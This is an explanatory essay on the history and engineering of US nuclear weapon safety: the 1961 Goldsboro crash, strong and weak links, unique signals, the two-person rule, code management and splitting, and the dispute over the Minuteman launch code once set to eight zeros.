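Sensors work less well for bombs than for missiles, because a bomb falls from an aircraft in normal delivery and can also do so in a crash. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and broke up between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the aircraft.

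Sandia engineers examined the bombs and reported on them the following month. The National Security Archive published much fuller versions of these reports in 2022, and they show that the two bombs behaved very differently:

| | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arming sequence | Started when the break-up of the aircraft pulled out the safing pins, then ran as in a real attack | Started, but stopped early |
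| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | At "safe" during the fall, but at "armed" after the impact |
| Condition on the ground | Almost intact | Broken apart |

The safeguards that depended on the bomb's release and fall did not protect the first bomb, because the crash reproduced both. Only the arm/safe switch prevented a detonation. The crew would normally have set it from the aircraft, but had not done so. A later Sandia evaluation concluded that this switch was all that "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe".

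The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) reports that the impact alone moved the second bomb's switch to "armed". A crash could therefore defeat the same kind of switch that had saved the first bomb. This is the best evidence against the view that the system worked, which is based on the fact that the crew had not armed the bomb and it did not go off.

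Accounts differ on how dangerous the second bomb was. One view is that it could have detonated if the impact had not also damaged the switch's contacts. The 1961 reports suggest a wider margin of safety, because without the parachute the bomb did not get far into its arming sequence. Some histories say that its conventional explosive went off when it hit the ground, but the official summary says there was no explosion. That summary does not mention how far the first bomb's arming sequence had run. The Archive at one point calls the switch the T-249, but Stevens describes the T-249 as the control box in the aircraft. Most likely both were at "safe", since the box controlled the switch.

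Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to such an accident. The parts were on their way to the Air Force, but nobody had installed them yet. After the accident, the Air Force took this type of bomb off alert until the work was finished. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that safety modifications reached weapons in the field.

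An incident in 1962 exposed the same weakness without a crash. At an overseas base, four bombs removed from an alert aircraft were found with their safety switches in the armed position. After seven months, a Sandia investigator traced the cause to a loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes. The nut had connected a disused heating circuit to an arming line.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

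These switches were easy to operate by accident because many responded to a steady 28 volts, the ordinary supply on an aircraft. Plummer and Greenwood explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that engineers had also assumed, without testing, that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and that a short circuit would disable the weapon. But some short circuits could spread the damage and make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

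From the late 1960s Sandia developed a design based on three principles, which Plummer and Greenwood call isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means surrounding the parts essential to a nuclear detonation with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. The space inside is the exclusion region. A perfect barrier would prevent intended detonations as well as accidental ones, so energy needs a way in, which runs through the strong links.

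Incompatibility means choosing signals unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. The two strong links typically sit in series along the energy path, so both must open for energy to pass. A crash like the one at Goldsboro might resemble flight closely enough to open one link, but it would not supply the signal of human intent that opens the other.

Inoperability covers accidents so severe that no barrier survives them. Engineers design at least one essential part, the weak link, to fail before the barrier and the strong links do. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so a jet fuel fire should ruin it permanently while the strong links still work. Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* defines the aim as keeping harmful energy out until the weapon can no longer work.

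The order of failure therefore matters more than the strength of any one part. A strong link that survives most fires is not enough if the weak link lasts longer. The two should sit close together so that the same heat reaches both. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation, from the early 1970s, the capacitor that served as the weak link was sometimes too far from the strong link, so a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first.

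With this approach, engineers don't have to predict every accident. Donnell advises them to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur, either together or in the worst possible order. They can't test every combination, so they have to design safety in from the start.

Strong and weak links control the electrical route to a detonation, but they cannot stop a fire or an impact from setting off the conventional explosive directly, as happened at Palomares. A separate rule for that case, one-point safety, requires that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

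### The unique signal

The signal that opens a strong link is a fixed sequence of events, often 24. Each event is one of two types, which engineers label A and B. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the process to a maze in which every step offers two directions and a single wrong turn leads to a permanent dead end. Steel teeth inside the strong link represent the correct sequence. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, and a wrong one locks it.

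If an accident produced A and B events purely at random, the chance of getting all 24 right would be:

(1/2)²⁴ = 1 in 16,777,216

But accidents do not produce random signals. A damaged cable may send the same pulse repeatedly, and a loose contact may alternate between two states. Mueller and colleagues call these tendencies "unknown and unknowable", because nobody can analyse how every wire and circuit board in an aircraft will behave in a crash. They therefore choose patterns that such tendencies make less likely to occur by accident.

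If the correct pattern contains twelve As and twelve Bs, and a fault produces A 70% of the time, the chance of an accidental match is 0.7¹² × 0.3¹², or about 1 in 136 million. That is about eight times less likely than if the fault produced A and B equally often. A good pattern also has to mix repeats and changes, because a faulty contact could easily produce a simple alternation of A and B, which has equal numbers of each.

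The main practical benefit is that engineers have to prove the safety of only the device that supplies the signal and the strong link that receives it, not the wiring between the cockpit and the weapon. This holds only if nothing between the two devices stores the pattern or passes on several events at once. If a computer between them had the whole sequence in memory, one fault might send all 24 events correctly, and the calculation above would be meaningless. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* warns that analysts frequently neglect this kind of dependence between events.

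The pattern is usually unclassified. Keeping it secret would not improve protection against accidents, since a fire is no more likely to produce a published pattern than a secret one. The pattern would also make a poor password. Anyone who knows it can get all 24 events right on the first attempt, and because it is normally fixed, the military could not simply change it after a leak, as it can with a PAL code. The military relies on the PAL and the guards to keep out a clever adversary.

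### Where the numerical limits came from

The limits on accidental detonation, one in a billion and one in a million, date from 1968. Until then a typical requirement was that the chance of a premature detonation should not exceed one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the political danger in this. Stevens reconstructs the reasoning. If the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion could be roughly:

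10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100

No official could have defended such a figure. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each accident, so Walske set separate limits for normal conditions and accidents. The limit for normal conditions was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which brought the risk for the whole stockpile down to about 1 in 100,000. For accidents he kept one in a million. A third limit allowed a chance of premature detonation as high as 1 in 10,000 between a missile's launch and the final arming signal.

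Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standards to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) repeats the limits for normal conditions and accidents almost unchanged. The order also states that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

### What happens if the links fail together

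No strong link has to meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents by itself. US analysts credit each one with failing in no more than about 1 in 1,000 accidents, a figure that allows for physical damage as well as false signals. An accidental signal is much less likely than that, so it should not be the weakest point. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

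The result depends heavily on the word "independently". Let *p* be the chance that one link fails, and let *c* be the share of those failures in which the same cause also defeats the other link. In the remaining cases, the second link still has its ordinary chance *p* of failing. The joint risk is then:

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of failures that also defeat the other link | Chance that both links fail | Compared with the limit |
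|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 (1.1 in 100,000) | 11 times |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |

A shared weakness that affects only one failure in a hundred thus outweighs everything else in the calculation. Even if stronger links cut *p* to 1 in 2,000, the joint risk would still be about five times the limit if *c* stayed at 1%. Estimating *c* is also much harder than estimating *p*, because engineers can test a single link in a furnace but may not have thought of every shared cause.

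Engineers try to keep *c* low by giving each link a different mechanism and pattern, so that one design flaw or stray signal does not defeat both links. Ideally, each link would also have its own weak link and its own way of passing energy. Plummer and Greenwood admit that "this is not always done", because weapons have little spare room and few kinds of weak link are acceptable. When they wrote in the late 1990s, the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no strong links of this type. In 2011, Donnell listed a requirement for at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

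Operating decisions can also disable a link that the designers provided. The B61-5 bomb was the first weapon with the new safety hardware, but the ageing F-4 fighters that carried it on alert for NATO had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code, as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert with one of the two main safeguards out of use. If the remaining link had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the risk in an accident would have been about a thousand times the limit.

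## How are launch authority and unlock codes divided among people?

A coded lock stops only people who lack the code. Much of nuclear use control therefore consists of rules about who may hold a code or key and who must be present when someone uses it. The main one is the two-person rule. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that it covers everyone except the President.

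### A Minuteman launch

Two officers share each shift in an underground Minuteman launch control centre. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes how, during the Cold War, each arriving officer put a personal padlock on the steel box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it alone. The departing crew also handed over a revolver for each officer and a card with the day's code for reading commands.

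A launch order is very short. According to Blair, it contains the war plan, the time to begin, an unlock code and an authentication code. An alarm sounds, and the crew hears the coded message over loudspeakers. The two officers then open both locks on the safe and compare the sealed authenticator with the message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before starting to enable or launch a missile.

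If the codes match, the officers enter the unlock code and turn their keys at the same time. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes a Cold War control centre where the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Blair estimates that the whole checklist takes a crew little more than a minute.

One crew's launch command counts as one vote, and a prompt launch needs a second vote from another control centre. A single vote starts a timer, which Air Force rules set to at least 30 minutes so that other centres can notice and cancel the command. If nobody cancels it, the missile can apparently still launch when the timer runs out, which would let the last surviving centre carry out a genuine order after an attack. In peacetime, other crews would be watching a rogue crew, because the rules require at least two centres to monitor each missile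 and be able to block its launch.

If only one launch control centre is still working, its crew normally loses the ability to launch. The centre's control panel may then contain only the code for cancelling launches. In a severe crisis, higher headquarters can restore the launch codes, but two full crews must serve in that centre, and both must authenticate any order.

One officer at a time may sleep during a normal shift. Both must stay awake if the authenticator container is unlocked, if someone may have compromised a code, or during most kinds of visits. A Department of Defense article describes a crew that planned to hand control of its missiles to another team while a camera crew visited.

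### A submarine launch

A submarine on patrol has no second control centre to watch it. For decades the Navy relied mainly on requiring several people for a launch to prevent unauthorized launches. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, both have to agree that the order is valid, and the weapons officer has to operate a separate trigger, which PBS NewsHour filmed during a drill on the USS Pennsylvania. But everyone involved lives on the same vessel, and a determined group might have been able to launch without an order.

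In 1992 a government commission recommended a device for submarines that would need a message from outside the vessel, and the Navy had it fully in use by October 1997. A key needed for launch is now kept in a safe on board, and nobody on the submarine knows the combination until it arrives with the launch order. Blair also says submarines received locks in 1997, which supports the Department of Defense handbook's account over Elliott's.

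On land, other crews can cancel a rogue crew's launch command. Nobody can do that at sea, so the Navy keeps the combination ashore. The disadvantage is that a loyal crew cannot fire if the headquarters that hold the combination are destroyed before sending it.

### What counts as two people

In the U.S. Air Force's general rules (2020), the "two-person concept" is meant to prevent or detect wrongdoing by "a lone individual". Both members of a team must know the task's safety requirements and be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act promptly. Both must also be certified under a personnel reliability programme, which includes medical checks. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team.

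Anyone who discovers that a person alone in a restricted area had a chance to tamper with a weapon must report a violation, even if nothing happened. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached anything critical. For example, a team member may use a lavatory that gives no access to the equipment.

Numbered seals help protect components when nobody is watching them directly. Missile crews inspect the seals on launch panels and coding equipment at every changeover. If all the seals on a component are broken or doubtful, two people must control it continuously until someone restores the seals.

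The two-person rule also covers software. Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), an independent contractor can check whether a program that controls missiles could contribute to an unauthorized launch. After a bit-for-bit comparison of the software, the government keeps it under two-person control until it is decertified or destroyed.

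Other rules separate knowledge from access. The Department of Defense bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might deliberately detonate a weapon without authority. A senior commander can visit a missile crew while one of its two officers is asleep, but only if the commander has not seen studies of unauthorized launches and does not know the current unlock codes.

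The two-person rule cannot fully apply in a single-seat aircraft, because the pilot is alone with the bomb. The Air Force does not let a pilot with only interim certification fly such an aircraft with nuclear weapons. Beyond that, much of the protection against unauthorized use depends on the bomb's PAL and on whether anyone has already unlocked it.

### Who holds which code

| Code or key | What it does | Who holds it |
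|---|---|---|
| President's card | Identifies the President to the Pentagon | The President or a military aide |
| Authentication code | Shows a crew that an order is genuine | Command centres, with a matching copy in the crew's safe |
| Enabling code for long-range forces | Unlocks the missile or aircraft launch system | High-level command centres, which send it with the order |
| PAL code for bombs in Europe | Unlocks the bomb | Military commands, and reportedly some air bases in encrypted form |
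| Launch keys | Start the launch once the other conditions are met | The crew |

Blair writes that only the Pentagon's war room and alternate command centres hold the codes that go into a launch order, so the President's card does not contain them. If the codes match, the crew has evidence that the message came from one of those centres, but it has to assume that the centre was acting for the President.

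PAL codes for weapons in Europe have reportedly been available in more places than the codes for long-range forces, though not to the people in charge of individual weapons. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* describes an early arrangement in which a central authority held the code and gave it to the American unit only after someone had authorized use. It pictures a young Air Force captain beside a runway, holding up a large blackboard with the code on it.

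War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that technicians unlock the PALs on ballistic missile warheads before fitting the warheads to the missile. If so, the unlock code in a Minuteman or submarine launch order operates a control on the launch system, not a lock in the warhead. A thief who removed such a warhead might find its PAL already open.

### Changing the codes

The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, says the military usually changes PAL codes on a regular schedule. Each change creates risk, because someone has to generate the new code, carry it to the weapon and install it correctly.

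The missile safety rules require two people to control any device that holds readable codes until someone overwrites, replaces or destroys the codes. Computers at Strategic Command and the missile base each calculate check numbers for a new set of codes, and the numbers must match. Anyone who has seen the check number that a missile's computer should produce may not enter that missile's silo until the computer has produced it.

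The equipment used to change codes on weapons with PALs had accumulated over 30 to 40 years, and its many versions had become hard to maintain. Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. It first became operational on November 30, 2001, for weapons in Europe, according to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*.

This was the start of full operation in Europe only. Sandia National Laboratories planned to replace the remaining equipment by early 2004, and its *Labs Accomplishments* (2008) still describes work to introduce the system at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons.

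The field equipment fits in a case the size of a small suitcase. It includes a cryptographic processor that looks like a large metal laptop, so accounts that place it inside the weapon are probably wrong. Staff use the system to plan, store and track codes, and to lock, unlock and recode weapons.

The main security improvement is that staff can recode a weapon without exposing the new code. The code stays encrypted until it reaches the weapon, so the person who connects the equipment does not need to be trusted with it. This works only for weapons that can handle encrypted codes, which the B61 bomb could do after a modification. The system did not change who may order a weapon's use, and whoever controls the encryption keys still needs supervision.

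### Splitting a code between two people

Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no single holder has all of it. The Air Force rules forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to have a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Their glossary also mentions a class of code material under "Two-Man Control Split Knowledge". The rules do not specify how to split the secret, though the method makes a large difference.

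The obvious way is to cut the code in half. If a code has 12 digits, each holder knows six and has to guess the other six:

10⁶ = 1,000,000 possibilities

The full code has a trillion (10¹²) possibilities, but someone who holds half of it has only a million left to try. The early five-digit mechanical locks were weaker. Each custodian reportedly knew two private digits and a shared middle one, which left only 100 combinations to try.

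A better way is to choose a random 12-digit number and add it to the code digit by digit, without carrying. Whenever a sum reaches 10 or more, only its last digit counts:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Code | 4 8 1 5 0 9 2 7 6 3 3 8 |
| Random number, for the first holder | 7 0 6 9 4 4 8 5 1 2 9 6 |
| Sum, for the second holder | 1 8 7 4 4 3 0 2 7 5 2 4 |

To recover the code, the two holders subtract the random number from the sum in the same way. Alone, each holder still faces all trillion possible codes. The first holder's random number was chosen without regard to the code. The second holder's sum fits every possible code, because for each one there is exactly one random number that would give that sum.

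This holds only if the random number is unpredictable and never reused. If two codes shared one random number, the person with the two sums could subtract them to learn the difference between the codes. Whoever creates a code also sees all of it, unless a machine generates it without displaying it.

With this method, losing either number also loses the code. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into several shares so that any group of holders of a chosen size can recover it. In a two-out-of-three scheme, the secret is the height of a straight line at zero, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can work out the line and find the secret, but one holder can't because many lines pass through a single point.

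Suppose the secret is 5 and the random slope is 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are then 8, 0 and 3. Someone with the first two points finds that the height changes by −8, which is equivalent to 3 because the two numbers differ by 11. Subtracting 3 from the first height, 8, gives the secret, 5. Someone with only one point cannot rule out any secret from 0 to 10. A real system would use a prime much larger than 11. It is not publicly known whether the United States uses this method for nuclear codes.

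### How many code sites should have to agree?

A simple calculation shows that the trade-off between keeping codes at few sites and at many depends heavily on how many sites must cooperate to release a code.

Suppose there are three code sites. Each has a 70% chance of surviving an attack and a 1% chance that someone there betrays its secret, and these chances are independent. If any one site can release the code, it is available unless all three are destroyed, and it is compromised if even one site betrays it:

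Available: 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

Compromised: 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If two sites must agree, the code is available when at least two survive and compromised when at least two betray it:

Available: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

Compromised: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

The table compares these with other arrangements.

| Sites that must cooperate | Code available after an attack | Code compromised |
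|---|---|---|
| The only site | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 78.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| Any two of five | 96.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three sites makes betrayal very unlikely to succeed, but it would probably leave the country unable to use its weapons after an attack. Requiring two of three is better than relying on a single site on both counts. Requiring two of five improves availability further. The code is then almost as available as when any one of three sites is enough, with about a thirtieth of the risk of compromise. A planner with enough sites can therefore improve "always" and "never" together, although the sites would need time and working communications to combine their shares.

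As with the failure of a weapon's two strong links, these risks are small only if the sites' secrets are exposed independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw, such as a fault in shared software, exposes every site's secret, the chance that at least two of the three are exposed rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. The chance that all three are exposed rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

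According to Blair, the American system for long-range forces is closest to the first arrangement. The Pentagon war room, the alternate centres and an airborne command post each hold what they need to send an order. This favours availability, but protection against betrayal then depends largely on the two-person rule and other checks inside each centre.

### What two people cannot stop

The two-person rule works best against someone acting alone. For illustration, suppose that 1 officer in 1,000 would try to launch without authority. If officers' intentions were independent, both members of a crew would be willing only once in a million crews. But suppose that a rogue officer could persuade or threaten a loyal partner 1 time in 50. Either officer could be the rogue, so the chance becomes roughly:

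2 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 25,000

That is 40 times higher. Placing the keys 12 feet apart does not stop one officer from forcing the other to turn a key at gunpoint. A second control centre protects against this because its crew is out of reach and can cancel the command. The submarine's combination comes from outside the vessel, which also protects against a conspiracy by the whole crew, since none of them has it.

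Adding people protects much less against false information that they all share. Crews in two control centres compare the same message with matching authenticators, so four officers can agree with no more evidence than one would have. Blair writes that a submarine crew would surface to confirm an order that came without a prior increase in alert. This check is more useful because it can provide new information, but it takes time and may reveal the submarine's position.

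An error can also begin before anyone sends an order. In an incident that Blair dates to 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night reporting 220 Soviet missiles heading for the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when a third call reported a false alarm, which Blair attributes to a defective computer chip. If Carter had ordered retaliation, the authenticators would have matched and the crews would have had no procedural reason to refuse.

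The effect of habit is harder to assess. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes how trainees practised the actions of a real launch in 25 to 30 simulator sessions. Such practice reduces mistakes and helps a crew act in time. It also teaches the second officer to check whether each step is correct, but not whether the order makes sense. Blair calls the military's response to an apparent attack "a rote enactment of a prepared script".

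Routine could also weaken the rule, because after hundreds of uneventful shifts an officer may trust a partner too much to watch closely. The Air Force tries to counter this by requiring people to report unreliable colleagues, as well as their own medical or other problems. It is hard to tell how well this works, because the number of people removed from duty does not measure how many unreliable ones remain.

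## Did the armed forces keep the locks in force?

A Minuteman missile crew today cannot launch without an unlock code from outside its control centre. According to Bruce Blair, crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to launch. Blair knew the procedure first-hand because he had been a Minuteman launch officer before he became an analyst. The National Park Service records that he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was responsible for 10 missiles, with a backup role for 40 more.

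### The eight zeros

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman force. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential for preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair then told him that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had set the locks to 00000000 and that every crew knew the code. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

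The zeros were part of official procedure, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. According to Blair, SAC used zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a genuine order. In a letter published as Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), he wrote more specifically that commanders feared an attack on the main headquarters would leave nobody able to authorize a launch.

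### What the Air Force denied

The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether the story was true. The Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by quoting the Air Force's own manuals. A manual in effect from June 1973 shows the launch enable panel with eight small dials, all at zero, and gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for dialling in anything else. A crew member turned a switch 45 degrees, which made a "secure code" available to a second panel. That panel then sent the missiles the command that prepared them to accept a launch order.

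In 1977 SAC replaced the panel. From then on, before turning the switch, crews had to dial in an unlock code that came with the launch order, or the missiles would not launch. SAC's official history for that year, which Blair quotes, describes the aim as ending the control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code".

Both sides may be literally right. The manual and the official history suggest that the control centre's equipment stored a real enabling code, and that the zeros were only the dial setting at which the switch released it. If so, eight zeros never enabled a missile, as the Air Force wrote. But this does not contradict Blair's main point that a crew could enable its missiles without receiving a code from anyone. Blair adds that the Air Force showed Congress a picture of the newer panel and did not mention the 1977 change.

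Maggelet (2019), a former technician who worked on PALs for the US Air Force in Europe, also denies the story in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert*. He calls it ridiculous, partly because the panel has six code wheels, not eight. He is probably describing the panel that SAC installed in 1977. Blair gives its normal setting as "P7" repeated six times, which would fit six wheels.

The evidence that the lock was open in the 1970s is therefore strong. There is much less evidence about who decided this and whether they deliberately hid it from civilian leaders. That evidence is mainly Blair's account and McNamara's memory of events about forty years earlier.

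### How long the lock stayed open

Popular accounts say the zeros lasted for "15 years" or "nearly 20 years". Elliott uses the longer figure for the time between when the locks were installed and when they were activated in 1977. That would put the installation in the late 1950s, before the first Minuteman missiles went on alert in October 1962.

That first alert came fifteen years before 1977, but the missiles probably had no such lock at first. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a memo of August 10, shows that officials were still waiting to consider a feasibility report before deciding on PALs for the missile. If McNamara did oversee the installation, it happened before he left office in February 1968.

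| Possible starting point | Time until 1977 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Nearly 20 years | Impossible, because no Minuteman was in service |
| First missiles on alert, October 1962 | 15 years | Unlikely, because officials had not yet decided on locks |
| Just after the August 1963 memo | 14 years | The earliest likely date for installation |
| McNamara's departure, February 1968 | 9 years | The latest date, if McNamara's account is right |
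| Manual of June 1973 | 4 years | The period for which Blair quotes documents |

If the lock was open from the day it was installed, it stayed open for between 9 and 14 years. An article from American Military University says SAC chose the zeros almost as soon as McNamara left, which would mean the lock was open for nine years, yet the same article speaks of "nearly two decades". It also gives the number of missiles as 50, but the whole force had 1,000. One squadron had 50, made up of the 10 and 40 missiles for which Blair shared responsibility.

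Strictly speaking, the device was a coded control on the launch system, though Blair and McNamara both called it a PAL. Elliott notes that some people call it a "permissive enable link". Kennedy's 1962 order covered only weapons for NATO commands, so SAC did not disobey it.

### Gaps in Europe

In Europe, where the order did apply, many weapons went without PALs for years. The White House had expected to finish installing them by August 1964, but in July the US Department of Defense (1964) sent McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, a schedule that still had installations planned for 1965 and 1966.

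The work was still incomplete ten years later, in 1974, when an armed quarrel broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. According to a memoir by Thomas Reed, who later became secretary of the Air Force, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many of the shorter-range American weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Kennedy had ordered the locks because of this danger. The military reportedly took another two years to finish installing them.

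But in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical combination locks, and some of those locks were in use as late as 1987. The two reports are compatible only if the military counted mechanical locks as PALs when it declared the work finished. The same confusion may affect the 1974 story. The Department of State's list from the later 1970s shows only mechanical locks for the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, which both Greece and Turkey operated. Some of the weapons that alarmed Schlesinger may therefore have had mechanical locks rather than no locks.

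### The Navy and the British

Ballistic missile submarines had no comparable control until 1997. The Navy argued that an enemy was unlikely to capture a weapon at sea, that no foreign forces had custody of its weapons, and that a submerged submarine might not receive the code. It did use PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when they were ashore.

The communications problem was real, because extremely low frequency radio, which reaches submarines at depth, could carry only about one bit per minute after error correction. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), so sending it this way would take about 20 minutes. Faster radio needs an antenna near the surface. But a launch order has to reach the submarine anyway, and a short code adds little to a message that can already get through. The Navy's other two arguments concerned outsiders and did not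 address a conspiracy among the crew.

Britain had no coded locks on its own nuclear bombs, the last of which it retired in 1998. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's WE.177 bomb had a simple key, like that of a bicycle lock, and needed no code. When officials raised the idea of stronger controls in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. British missile submarines reportedly still need no code from ashore to launch. Each carries a sealed letter in which the Prime Minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

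### Delegated authority and lost cards

Even a perfect lock does not keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with the President if the President has already delegated it. In 1948, before such locks existed, Harry Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to choose when to drop one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that some later presidents loosened their control by delegating launch authority to military commanders in advance. Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that delegated this authority for emergencies in which commanders could not reach the President, and Johnson later revised them.

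Advance delegation and the all-zero codes both responded to the fear that an attack would kill the leadership before it could give an order. Under delegation, the President authorized a few senior commanders to act, whereas the all-zero codes gave every crew the technical means to launch without any authority. Delegation also makes a false order harder to recognize. In his 2008 letter, Blair argues that in many wartime scenarios a general could have issued an order that looked lawful, and that launch crews would have had no way to tell whether it was.

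Presidents have also lost the codes that identify them. Bill Clinton's were reportedly missing for months. Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI found it in a hospital bin. These codes don't unlock anything, so the greater risk was that the President might have trouble proving his identity during an attack, which would be a failure on the "always" side.

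### Was SAC's choice defensible?

The story of the zeros suggests that people will defeat a safeguard that threatens their mission. SAC planned to launch its missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces late in the Cold War, as saying that this system "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Planners who cared this much about speed had little reason to accept a code that might arrive late or not at all.

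In SAC's defense, it had other barriers to unauthorized use. The missiles were in guarded silos in the United States, out of allies' reach, and a launch normally took two crews. Losing the few headquarters that held the code could also have left 1,000 missiles useless.

Some of those barriers were weak in practice. Blair writes that crews regularly slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored the violations. His letter also hints at a prank in which a departing crew took the authentication codes and sent them back under the covers of the next crew's dinner plates. If the Air Force tolerated such lapses, it could not rely on the two-person rule to make up for an open lock.

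SAC could also have taken the less drastic step of giving the code to several command centres rather than every crew, as the military has done since 1977. It is not clear whether communications in the 1960s were good enough for this, but the fear of losing headquarters did not by itself require SAC to set the code to zeros.

The Navy was exempt, so its submarines had no coded control, but a secretary of defense could know that and plan around it. By contrast, McNamara believed that the Minuteman force had a working lock, so he had no reason to ask for a substitute. SAC may have had a defensible case for readiness, but it should have made that case to the civilians who were relying on the lock.

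SAC replaced the all-zero codes to save money. It wanted fewer missile crews, and because the remaining crews would have more frequent shifts, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. This weakened the two-person rule, so SAC compensated by requiring a code from outside. Blair had been urging the Air Force to activate the locks since he left it in 1974, and in 1977 he published an article with Garry Brewer on the terrorist threat. But the passage he quotes from SAC's history attributes the change to letting officers sleep on shift and does not mention terrorism. SAC accepted a working lock in return for a practical benefit, as officers had earlier accepted locks in exchange for dispersal.

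### How someone could have found out sooner

An ordinary test of the lock would not have exposed the problem. According to Blair, the missiles accepted a launch command only when the dials were at zero, so an engineer who tried a wrong setting would have concluded that the lock worked. A more useful test would have been to give a crew a simulated launch order with no unlock code and see whether it could still enable its missiles, as crews could have before 1977.

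The information was not hard to find. The 1973 manual was unclassified, and thousands of officers had used the checklist. An inspector from the secretary of defense's office who watched a crew go through it would have seen no step for entering a code. The officers may not have known that officials in Washington believed otherwise, and those officials apparently never asked them.

Regular code changes would also have helped. The Air Force now replaces the launch and enable codes of its Minuteman III missiles every year in an operation called Olympic Step, according to MilitarySpot. The codes come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to a Department of Defense article, so the missile crews do not choose their own. With a new code due every year, a unit could not easily leave its dials at zero. But someone still has to check that the new code is in the equipment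 and that the crew does not have a copy.
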